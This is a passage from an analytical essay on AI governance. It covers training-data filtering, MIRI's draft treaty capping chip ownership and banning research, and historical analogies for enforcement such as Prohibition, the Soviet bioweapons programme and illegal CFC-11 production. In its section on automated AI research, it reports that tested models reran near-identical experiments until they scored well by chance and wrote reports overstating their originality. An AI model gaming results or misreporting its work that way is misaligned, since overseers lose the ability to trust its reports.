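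The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text on those topics. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This is a major advantage for open-weight models, because suppression after training is usually easy to undo.

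Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied with a question, so a model with a search engine could make up for some of what it had not learned. The experiments also used small models, and a larger one might work out more of the missing knowledge from harmless science. Dangerous facts about a pathogen can also help someone make a vaccine, so a filtered model may be less useful to biologists who study pathogens, even if everyone else notices no difference. A developer could offer those biologists an unfiltered model on its own servers and publish only the filtered one.

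Filtering training data works much less well against hacking. A model learns to find software flaws largely from the same material it needs to learn to write and repair programs. Removing that material would also take away its programming ability, one of the main reasons people want open models.

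## Proposals to restrict AI research and cap private chip ownership

Most of the rules described so far let companies keep training stronger models, as long as they report, test or guard them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, want governments to stop that training. Four of them have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt might last decades, until scientists can build such systems safely. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist yet. But their draft is the strictest proposal to specify limits, institutions and inspections, which makes it possible to assess its effects.

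### Limits on training and chips

The draft would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The European limit is ten times higher and the American ones are a hundred times higher, and crossing those only brings extra duties. DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have broken the rule. Developers would need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations but could do smaller ones freely. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

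To enforce this, inspectors must know where the chips are, so anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the same computing power in other chips, would have to keep them in a registered data centre that inspectors can monitor. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of a small unregistered cluster would struggle to complete a forbidden run.

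Gaming cards also count if there are enough of them. The draft measures computing power in TPP, as the American export rules do, and by that measure 16 H100s equal about 48 RTX 4090s. Hardly any household owns that many, but a university laboratory or an esports arena might. The definition would cover their cards because it includes chips that are merely in the same place. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip for later.

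The chip limit would soon fail if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years, about two RTX 4090s could then do what takes 16 H100s today, and inspectors would have to monitor home computers. They doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone made training 7.2 times as efficient, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

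### Which research would be illegal

The draft restricts methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training on scattered computers, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient ones. An international office would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which would have to stop. Governments would also have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. The office could also restrict other approaches to AI that began to look promising, such as imitating the brain more closely.

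Scientists could still work on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, provided the work did not advance general abilities. This boundary would be hard to draw in advance. Google's researchers designed the transformer for machine translation, a specific application, so an official reading their plans in early 2017 would probably have approved them. To catch a similar advance, the office would have to supervise much applied research as well.

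Small improvements raise the same difficulty. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024 the contest produced Muon, a new procedure for adjusting a model's weights, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train a model with a trillion weights. Contestants use eight H100s, so a run takes roughly a thousandth of the 10²² operations at which the draft's supervision begins. No limit on computing would have affected Muon's invention. A research ban could have, but only if officials had judged a 21 percent cut in training time in a hobbyists' contest to be a step towards superintelligence.

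### Who would decide, and how they would check

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. They could admit other members, but until they did, every other country would be subject to definitions set by these two. The head of the agreement's technical body could immediately change which research is forbidden if waiting seemed dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

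Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with scientists whose work came close to restricted research, and to punish those who carried it out. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Developers who wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show inspectors all their code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that somebody had done restricted research.

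The draft also allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their spies and satellites. If sanctions and other pressure failed, countries could sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop a dangerous project, even in a state that had never signed.

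Scher and colleagues think the number of people to monitor is manageable. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Several million people, and perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

### Eight chips and 99.9 percent

Yudkowsky and Soares would set the chip limit lower, suggesting in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, another page of their book's online supplement, that nobody should own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They admit that this would hamper some interesting projects, but think a limit that is too high could kill everyone. Judge Warren reasoned the same way about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. This reasoning supports a low limit but doesn't show where to set it, since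 it would equally justify lowering the limit from sixteen chips to eight or from eight to one. Choosing eight requires some estimate of what people could do with nine, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not give.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a research ban as well as a cap on private chip ownership, because people could study existing models to learn how intelligence works and then invent methods that need fewer chips. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form underground networks. They expect the police to break up such networks, just as the police would stop someone enriching uranium in a garage.

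They cite no evidence for their guess that illegality would deter 99.9 percent of people. The guess is plausible for companies, which have a lot to lose and employ lawyers to keep them out of trouble. Most scientists also want a salary and a reputation, which are hard to earn from work they have to hide. Nuclear physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940 without any law requiring it, and 93 percent of researchers in one survey of pathogen laboratories accepted that the government should regulate their microbes.

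But the physicists were afraid of Hitler, and Breit's committee promised them credit later. Where people thought a restriction was wrong, as many cryptographers did, some defied it openly and others helped them. AI researchers disagree deeply about whether their work is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a ban would work much better if people widely understood the danger, so their figure may describe a world where people already agree with them.

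Even if the figure is right, the number of people it represents depends on the group. One in a thousand of the leading companies' technical staff is five people, and one in a thousand conference attendees is 70, few enough for police to watch. But if ten million people know enough to try, 10,000 would be left. Few of them could invent anything important alone, though they could spread what others had invented.

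### The case for acting early

Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, argues that governments may lose the ability to impose one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that would make it harder to restrain AI. He rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse:

- methods keep getting more efficient
- a new approach to AI needs far less computing, or models become dangerous simply by running for longer
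- someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model
- someone releases such a model
- someone releases an AI that can survive and copy itself without human help.

The list includes training a dangerous model, even if the developer keeps it secure. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but can run it on a few. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how a country could prove to a rival that it had deleted them all. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones.

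Barnett rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse, but also writes that it might become effectively irreversible. So far, chips remain concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But the amount added each quarter doubles every nine months, so even a small share elsewhere soon amounts to many chips.

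These ratings are one researcher's judgement. He acknowledges that nobody can tell in advance where a point of no return lies, so he concludes that governments should act early. Someone who thinks the danger is remote could accept everything he says about reversibility and still prefer to wait, because restrictions have drawbacks too. His immediate recommendations are much milder than the treaty. He wants governments to find out where the chips are, build location checks into new ones, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and learn what AI companies are doing. He also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so that they rent computing power instead. That would hurt laboratories that work with confidential data or need to change the hardware.

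### Whether the cure is worse

A computing expert who was a leading adviser to the US government on AI chip export controls fears that controls this strict could themselves cause an irreversible catastrophe. Whoever ran them would hold great power, because enforcement would have to be severe and because so much depends on the chips. A government could use that power to make itself permanent. The expert thinks this is especially likely while many democracies are weakening, and that the result could be worse than the dangers the controls are meant to prevent.

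The expert thinks AI chips are a poor match for uranium, although supporters of strict controls often compare the two. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure that a power station uses it only for electricity without monitoring the people who use the power. An AI chip is a general-purpose tool, so checking how people use it means looking at their work. The expert spent months searching for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The expert does support some export controls, as well as rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

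Scher and colleagues' partial answer is for inspectors to allow only slow links between chips. With current methods, training requires much faster links than running a finished model does, so people could still use existing models without anyone reading what they typed. But inspectors cannot use link speed to tell harmless training from dangerous training, so the draft requires developers to hand over their code and data. Slow links also would not help if running an existing model became dangerous.

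They also reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. This is a good reason to worry about AI companies, but a weaker reason to trust two governments with a veto over everyone's research, since one is already authoritarian and the other could become so.

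Scott Alexander defends Plan A's milder proposal, which would register AI chips and require buyers such as Google to get permission before reselling them. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he guesses that this would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying its regulations are. He also points out that almost nobody called it a dictatorship when, in January 2026, the Trump administration required chip makers to investigate their customers and certify the security of their sites before selling certain chips to China.

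Alexander's comparison with ordinary industrial rules is convincing for registration and inspection, but less so for the part of Plan A under which either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips in any data centre remotely. No regulator of eggs or medicines has a comparable power, and it is close to what the export control expert fears. His defence also does not cover MIRI's research ban, which would involve interviewing scientists and tracking their jobs. That is surveillance, even if it applies to only a few thousand people.

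The two plans take opposite positions on publication. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but would require them to publish the research behind their closed models. Any company with enough chips could then build a comparable model, so no single company or country could get far ahead. This would keep research open, but would also make home training possible sooner. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban on open weights and drop the requirement to publish.

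### What would happen to home computers

Under Plan A, nobody would need a licence for a laptop or phone. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments might tax or cap it, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s if there is no economic boom.

This alarmed some readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog. One had built a home computer from old server parts and feared that the law would eventually cover such machines. Alexander himself says the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year. At that rate, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $14,000 in 2035. A fixed limit that now affects laboratories and companies would then affect keen amateurs too.

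The MIRI draft would slow this fall in prices by restricting research on better chips, but that would leave far more people worse off. Scher and colleagues hope the research restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but they note that some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips. If engineers could not improve those processes, phones and ordinary computers would improve more slowly too.

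Other readers doubted that a chip could run games but not train AI, since both consist largely of the same multiplications and additions. A defender of the plan replied that training on graphics cards costs much more than training on specialised chips, and that the law often draws arbitrary lines. American food inspectors tolerate three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter, for example, but not four. Another reader answered that food makers don't earn more by allowing extra hairs, whereas chip makers would design products just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the 4090 D and 5090 D. Those cards also show that a company can weaken a chip's AI performance while still letting it run games well, although buyers still found them useful for AI.

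One reader suggested raising the limit over time, letting home computers become more powerful as long as they stayed far behind the largest systems. That would protect hobbyists, but it would not satisfy MIRI's researchers, because they worry about what an AI can do, and a dangerous model would still be dangerous if larger ones existed.

### Can anyone keep a method secret?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing dangerous knowledge does more harm than good, by comparing how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the method anyway or cannot apply it. They gain most when they are skilled enough to use a result but not to find it, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if a remedy exists and is easy to distribute, and if publication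 gets more people to work on it.

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because a company can write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. Other flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier defeated the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. Owners had to give up master keys to protect themselves fully. Misuse of AI often exploits human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and nobody can send out a fix for those. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion does not by itself support secrecy.

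Their analysis suggests that a ban on publication would mainly hold back groups such as start-ups, universities and skilled amateurs. The leading companies could probably discover an important training method themselves, and most people could not use it even if they read about it. To stop the leading companies, governments would have to restrict the research as well.

Companies already keep methods secret for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. Developers publish so little that Scher and colleagues could confidently estimate the training compute of only some leading models. This secrecy delays rivals, but sometimes only briefly. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason. The following January, DeepSeek and Moonshot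 each published a method that gave similar results. They knew from o1 that such a method existed, which was a valuable clue.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. By 2023, all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google, most of them to found or join start-ups. In California, employers cannot forbid staff to work for a competitor, though trade secrets remain protected. A treaty could reduce this movement, but it would also put many specialists out of work. Scher and colleagues suggest paying them to do other work, as Western governments did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Barnett warns that the system would weaken if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate.

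A research ban would probably still limit the spread of knowledge better than commercial secrecy does. DeepSeek and Moonshot found their methods because they could pay large teams to look for them, and a ban would end such work in every country that enforced it. Discoveries would become rarer, and the people who made them would have trouble testing them at scale. But a ban could not contain existing knowledge, because millions of people already have the papers and code behind today's models, and no government could collect every copy.

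### When the researcher is a machine

Interviews, penalties and offers of asylum are aimed at human researchers. Barnett expects restrictions on them to become far less effective once AI can do the research itself.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of how close AI is to automating AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new way of improving a trained model. Researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, but neither AI had seen it or could look it up. GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by adapting older techniques, achieved 15 percent of the published method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by chance, and their reports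 made the results look more original than they were. Two newer models that probably knew the published method still failed to match it.

Other tests had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. Prime Intellect had several models compete to improve a training procedure without internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked public progress on seven problems, including two training contests that AI has helped with, and found no clear acceleration. This would not include any discoveries that companies kept private.

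This appears to be changing. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new ideas in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, while earlier models had mostly adjusted the existing record. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Models may soon pass a test that they failed in October 2026.

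The chip limit would not stop automated research from starting. Three thousand hours of chip time is about eight days on 16 chips, so anyone with the largest unregistered cluster could run experiments like Epoch AI's undetected. Larger experiments would still need more chips, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies computing as a bottleneck that could slow such work. Limits on chips would therefore still be of some use after limits on researchers had lost most of their value.

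The draft's promise that people could keep using existing models would be harder to keep. Scher and colleagues made it because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that the plan would work less well the longer governments waited. If a model already in use could do so, inspectors would have to check what everyone with a suitable computer was asking it to do. The export control expert's objection about privacy would then apply to ordinary users.

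### What would be lost

Work that earlier sections described gives an idea of what the draft would allow.

| Work | Computing | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's cheap reasoning model (2025) | 26 minutes on 16 H100s | Computing allowed, method possibly restricted |
| The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) | About 2 × 10²² operations each | Needs permission, approved methods only |
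| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | About 6 × 10²² operations | Needs permission, and the scattered training is probably illegal |
| DeepSeek's V3 (2024) | About 3 × 10²⁴ operations | Illegal |

*Deep Ignorance* was research on making open models safer. Repeating it under the draft would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for each model, and the data-filtering method would have to be on the approved list. The technical body could exempt safety tests, medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ operations, but either government could veto an exemption.

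Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and start-ups could still build products on them. Universities could train small models with known methods, study most applications of AI, and teach everything except forbidden research. The leading developers would lose their main activity, which is building better models. Academics who work on general training methods and engineers who design AI chips would also lose their main work.

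The loss of research on general-purpose AI would far exceed the standard set out earlier, which was a third of a field's output for five years. The draft's supporters would not consider this a failure, because the draft is meant to end most of that research. They would still count as a loss the medicines and scientific discoveries that better general models might have produced, and Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits first among the plan's disadvantages. They do not list slower progress in ordinary computers, which could affect more people than anything else in the draft.

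Nobody has estimated how much harmless AI research the ban would stop by accident. The number of people directly affected may lie between the 5,000 company staff and the 70,000 conference attendees, but many of the attendees work on applications that the draft permits. Supporters could narrow the range at little expense by asking several experts to mark independently which of one year's papers from a large AI conference the draft would forbid. If the experts often disagreed, scientists could not be expected to know which research was legal.

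## Whether prohibitions favour those willing to break them

People who oppose a ban on research or hardware often say that only honest people will obey it. The argument has four steps:

1. A ban makes law-abiding people stop.
2. Other people carry on.
3. Those who carry on gain an advantage over those who stopped.
4. The ban therefore makes the world more dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

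Everything before the last step is usually true, because people who break a ban get ahead of those who obey it. But a lead over someone who has stopped may not be worth much, so the danger could still have fallen. The claim that bans *reliably* favour rule-breakers is true only if the last step holds nearly every time.

The dispute over open-weight models in summer 2026 was partly about whether a ban would restrict only law-abiding users. Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who wrote that published weights spread around the world within minutes. An American ban would therefore "only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad downloaded the models anyway. The Week's *AI* reports that 200 smaller technology companies told officials much the same. Many such companies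 had something to lose from a ban. A July letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and others, quoted by the Atlantic Council, cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Dario Amodei, who favours mandatory testing, made a similar argument in Anthropic's July statement. He wrote that banning American businesses from using the models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

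MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, compares Peng's claim to the old slogan, "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." He replies that many governments banned guns anyway and made the public much safer. They also outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse images, even though some people still break those laws. He wants to ban only the open models that fail a safety test, and argues that the government could enforce this through download sites and cloud companies. He thinks the real gap in enforcement is abroad, and hopes to close it by cooperating with China.

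Peng and MacCarthy are partly talking about different bans. A ban on all Chinese open models would mostly stop harmless use, whereas a ban on models that fail a test would burden honest users much less. But the comparison with guns makes the case for MacCarthy's side look stronger than it is. Each new gun owner needs another gun that somebody has to make and deliver, while a model's weights cost almost nothing to copy. Copyright is a closer comparison, and copyright law has made piracy less convenient without ending it. That may be enough for films, where one more illegal copy does little damage, but it isn't enough for a model that a single user could use to cause a catastrophe.

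### Ahead of the others, but doing less

Suppose law-abiding people do 95 percent of the work in some field, and people who would ignore a ban do the other 5 percent. These numbers, and the ones that follow, are only illustrative. When the ban starts, the law-abiding stop. The rule-breakers have to hide, so an hour of their work achieves only 30 percent of what it used to. But success now pays better, so they work half as hard again. The field's useful effort falls to

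0.05 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.0225,

or 2.25 percent of its former level. Rule-breakers now do all of the work instead of a twentieth of it, yet they achieve less than half of what they did before. To achieve more than before, they would have to work over three times as hard.

How much safer the ban makes everyone depends on how much work the harm requires. If it requires as much work as the whole field does in a year, the ban would lengthen the rule-breakers' project from 20 years to about 44. Most would give up, or the police would find them. A project a thousand times smaller would take 16 days instead of seven, so the ban would make almost no difference.

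The ban could make matters worse if law-abiding people were supplying the defence. Suppose a tenth of their work, or 9.5 percent of the field's total, went into protecting others from misuse. That would be nearly twice the rule-breakers' entire effort before the ban. A ban on everything would leave 2.25 percent for attack and nothing for defence. A ban that exempted defensive work would leave more than four times as much defence as attack, which is better than no ban.

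Such an exemption is hard to write for software security because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. In biology, defenders may have less to lose from a restriction. Amodei worries that a capable model could help an attacker quickly, while protecting the public from a new disease would take years even in the best case.

The result also changes if the rule-breaker is a country, which does not have to hide from its own police. If it did 30 percent of the work before a treaty and then increases its effort by half without losing productivity, it alone does 45 percent of the former total. It is then ahead of everyone else and doing more than before.

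These estimates leave out two effects that work in opposite directions. Rule-breakers often learn from work that law-abiding people publish, so a ban that stops publication slows the rule-breakers further. But the calculation also holds the number of rule-breakers fixed, and if the forbidden activity is profitable, new people will take it up.

### Drink, drugs and the price of breaking the law

Alcohol is a good test because millions of people still wanted it when the United States banned its manufacture and sale nationwide from 1920 to 1933. Nobody kept proper records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that it fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered within several years to 60 or 70 percent. Consumption was almost the same just after the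 ban ended as in the ban's last years, which suggests that the law was by then having little effect, or that old habits were slow to return.

Other estimates of the drop are smaller. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that the national ban reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by about 10 to 20 percent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that considers Prohibition a failure, cites an estimate that purchases fell by perhaps 20 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30. It also points out that drinking had been declining since 1910 and was lowest during the depression of 1921, so the law explains only part of the early fall. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the effect was modest and that the ban might even have increased drinking. One possible reason is that evading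 the law was cheap, so prices did not rise much.

Prohibition was therefore much less effective than the illustrative ban. People could make alcohol with simple equipment, customers would pay for it, and new suppliers replaced the old ones. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) note in *The Market for Illegal Goods* that most legal producers left the business. The producers who replaced them were better at supplying illegal bars and at evading or bribing the police. They were probably worse at making drink cheaply, since otherwise they would have dominated the market when it was legal. On most of these estimates, the ban shifted the trade to criminals while people drank somewhat less.

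Becker and colleagues also work out when enforcement draws more resources into an illegal trade. The answer depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. If enforcement raises suppliers' costs by a small percentage Δ*c*, and they pass all of it on to customers, total spending changes by

Δ*R* = (1 + *ε*)Δ*c*,

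where *ε* is the elasticity, a negative number. Studies of illegal drugs vary widely and the data are poor, but a typical estimate is about −0.5. In that case a 10 percent rise in costs reduces consumption by 5 percent and raises spending by 5 percent. If demand kept the same elasticity while the price doubled, people would use about 29 percent less and spend 41 percent more. In a competitive market, suppliers use up that money in making, moving and hiding the product and in paying for the risk of punishment. The suppliers who avoid arrest earn more as penalties get tougher.

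If customers have good substitutes, a prohibition instead reduces both the quantity sold illegally and the money spent on it. With an elasticity of −2, doubling the price would cut consumption by three-quarters and spending by half. The high prices of smuggled advanced AI chips suggest that Chinese demand for them is more like demand for drugs. The theory fits research methods less well because researchers usually give them away. A ban would stop scientists from earning a reputation by publishing, and most of them would have no black market to sell to. But a company or government that could use a secret method itself would still have a reason to look for one.

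Becker and colleagues conclude that a tax can reduce consumption more than a ban. Suppose a product costs $10 to make legally and $30 to make illegally, including the costs of concealment and the risk of prison. A tax of just under $20 would raise the legal price almost to $30. Legal firms could still undercut illegal suppliers, so the police would have few of them to catch. The threat of punishment has to remain, because it keeps the illegal cost at $30.

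Reporting duties and safety tests for AI companies work a little like such a tax, since companies have no reason to hide as long as obeying costs less than hiding. But a tax still lets people buy the product, so it is unsuitable for something that one buyer could use to kill thousands.

Bans can still be worthwhile. Becker and colleagues' reasoning implies that, with an elasticity of −0.5, a drug war makes sense only if the drug's harm to others is more than twice its value to users. Drug policy may or may not meet that condition, but someone who expects a forbidden AI model to kill everyone will think an AI ban easily meets it. The dispute therefore depends on how dangerous the models are.

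### A treaty without inspectors

The clearest case of a rule-breaker gaining from a ban is the Soviet Union under the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal to ban these weapons separately from chemical ones, then changed its mind in 1971. It signed the Convention the following year.

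At about the time the Americans stopped their biological weapons programme, the Soviet government decided to build a large new one around recent advances in biotechnology (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The Soviet programme broke the treaty for nearly two decades. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover. One supposedly civilian network alone employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. This is a warning that exemptions for peaceful work give violators a way to hide banned work.

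The treaty had no inspectors to investigate that cover. In April 1979 anthrax escaped in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The first defector's account suggested it was ten times larger than they had thought.

The Soviet Union clearly gained an advantage in biological weapons, but it is less clear that the treaty made the world more dangerous. Without it, both superpowers might have kept their biological weapons programmes, and more countries might have started them. Giving up these weapons was also less risky for the United States because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the treaty let it continue defensive research.

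American deception may have encouraged the Soviet cheating. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes how the US government spread false hints in the late 1960s that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Soviets already suspected this, and their belief that the Americans had never stopped gave their own programme some impetus. Even honest compliance might not have reassured them, since neither side could check the other. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not rule out that Russia still keeps parts of the programme.

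### A banned gas in the air

Cheating was much easier to catch under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The treaty banned production of CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, for nearly all purposes from 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak the gas, so emissions should have kept falling slowly. Instead they rose, according to estimates in *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) from NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency.

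| Period | World emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China's emissions (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 or 2014–2018 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Each world total could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes, but the estimates of change are more precise. Two independent networks, with 13 remote stations in total, supplied the measurements. In 2018 a team led by the NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka announced that emissions had risen. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, scientists then used wind patterns and stations in East Asia to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

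Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that somebody secretly broke the ban by making 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year between 2013 and 2018. Reported production in all developing countries combined had peaked at under 50,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s. Chinese factory inspections in 2018 and 2019 found only small amounts, far less than the air samples indicated.

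Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the research and related investigations led the Chinese government to crack down. By 2019, emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Montzka and colleagues expect the illegal production to add less than 60 parts per trillion of chlorine to the atmosphere in future, provided the cheating doesn't resume. If emissions had continued at their average rate for 2002 to 2016, they would have added about 300 parts per trillion by 2100.

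After 2010, rule-breakers made practically all the new CFC-11 for foam, which gave them a near-total relative advantage. The ban still succeeded because each illegal tonne did little damage and the ozone layer could withstand a few years of cheating. Law-abiding foam makers also had replacement gases. Some of those damage the ozone layer too, and countries are phasing them out, as *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* explains.

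Enforcement is still imperfect. Nobody has found the source of the rest of the CFC-11 increase, because the measuring stations do not cover the whole world well enough. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found continuing emissions of about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, which also damages the ozone layer. Factories are still allowed to use it to make other chemicals, so these emissions alone do not prove that anyone broke the rules. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* also points to growing unreported production.

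Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI research would have no equivalent of the atmosphere, where CFC-11 can be measured. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but a new algorithm may leave no trace outside the computer where someone wrote it. Inspectors would also need to detect violations quickly. About five years passed between the first rise in CFC-11 emissions and the announcement. If AI methods became three times as efficient each year, a cheat who went unnoticed for five years would then need only 1/243 as much computing for the same result.

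### The most optimistic person decides

People may also break a ban because they think the forbidden act would do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this becomes more likely as more people are able to act. Suppose several laboratories have each discovered a method that would do more harm than good if published. All care only about the common good, but each estimates the effect of publication with some random error. If any one wrongly thinks that publishing the method would help, it publishes it, and everyone gets the method.

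Let *p* be the chance that one laboratory makes this mistake. With *N* laboratories judging independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

In the main example, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to the true harm. A single laboratory has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent with four laboratories, 58 percent with five, and 97 percent with 20. The chance rises even though no laboratory becomes more reckless, because the most optimistic one determines whether the work is published.

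This matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that a ban would deter 99.9 percent of people. If the ban left five people able and willing to publish, the chance that at least one of them did would still be 58 percent in the example. With 70 people left, publication would be practically certain. Most people who know some AI could not make an important discovery alone, so fewer people count toward these totals. Those who ignore a ban are probably more optimistic than average about their work, however, so the formula may understate the risk from each of them. But if they all rely on the same mistaken evidence, adding more people raises the risk less than the formula suggests.

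Bostrom and colleagues want people in this position to share their reasoning, vote, or defer to a common authority. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in February 1975. They could keep to it partly because it was short and ended with rules that let most of the work continue.

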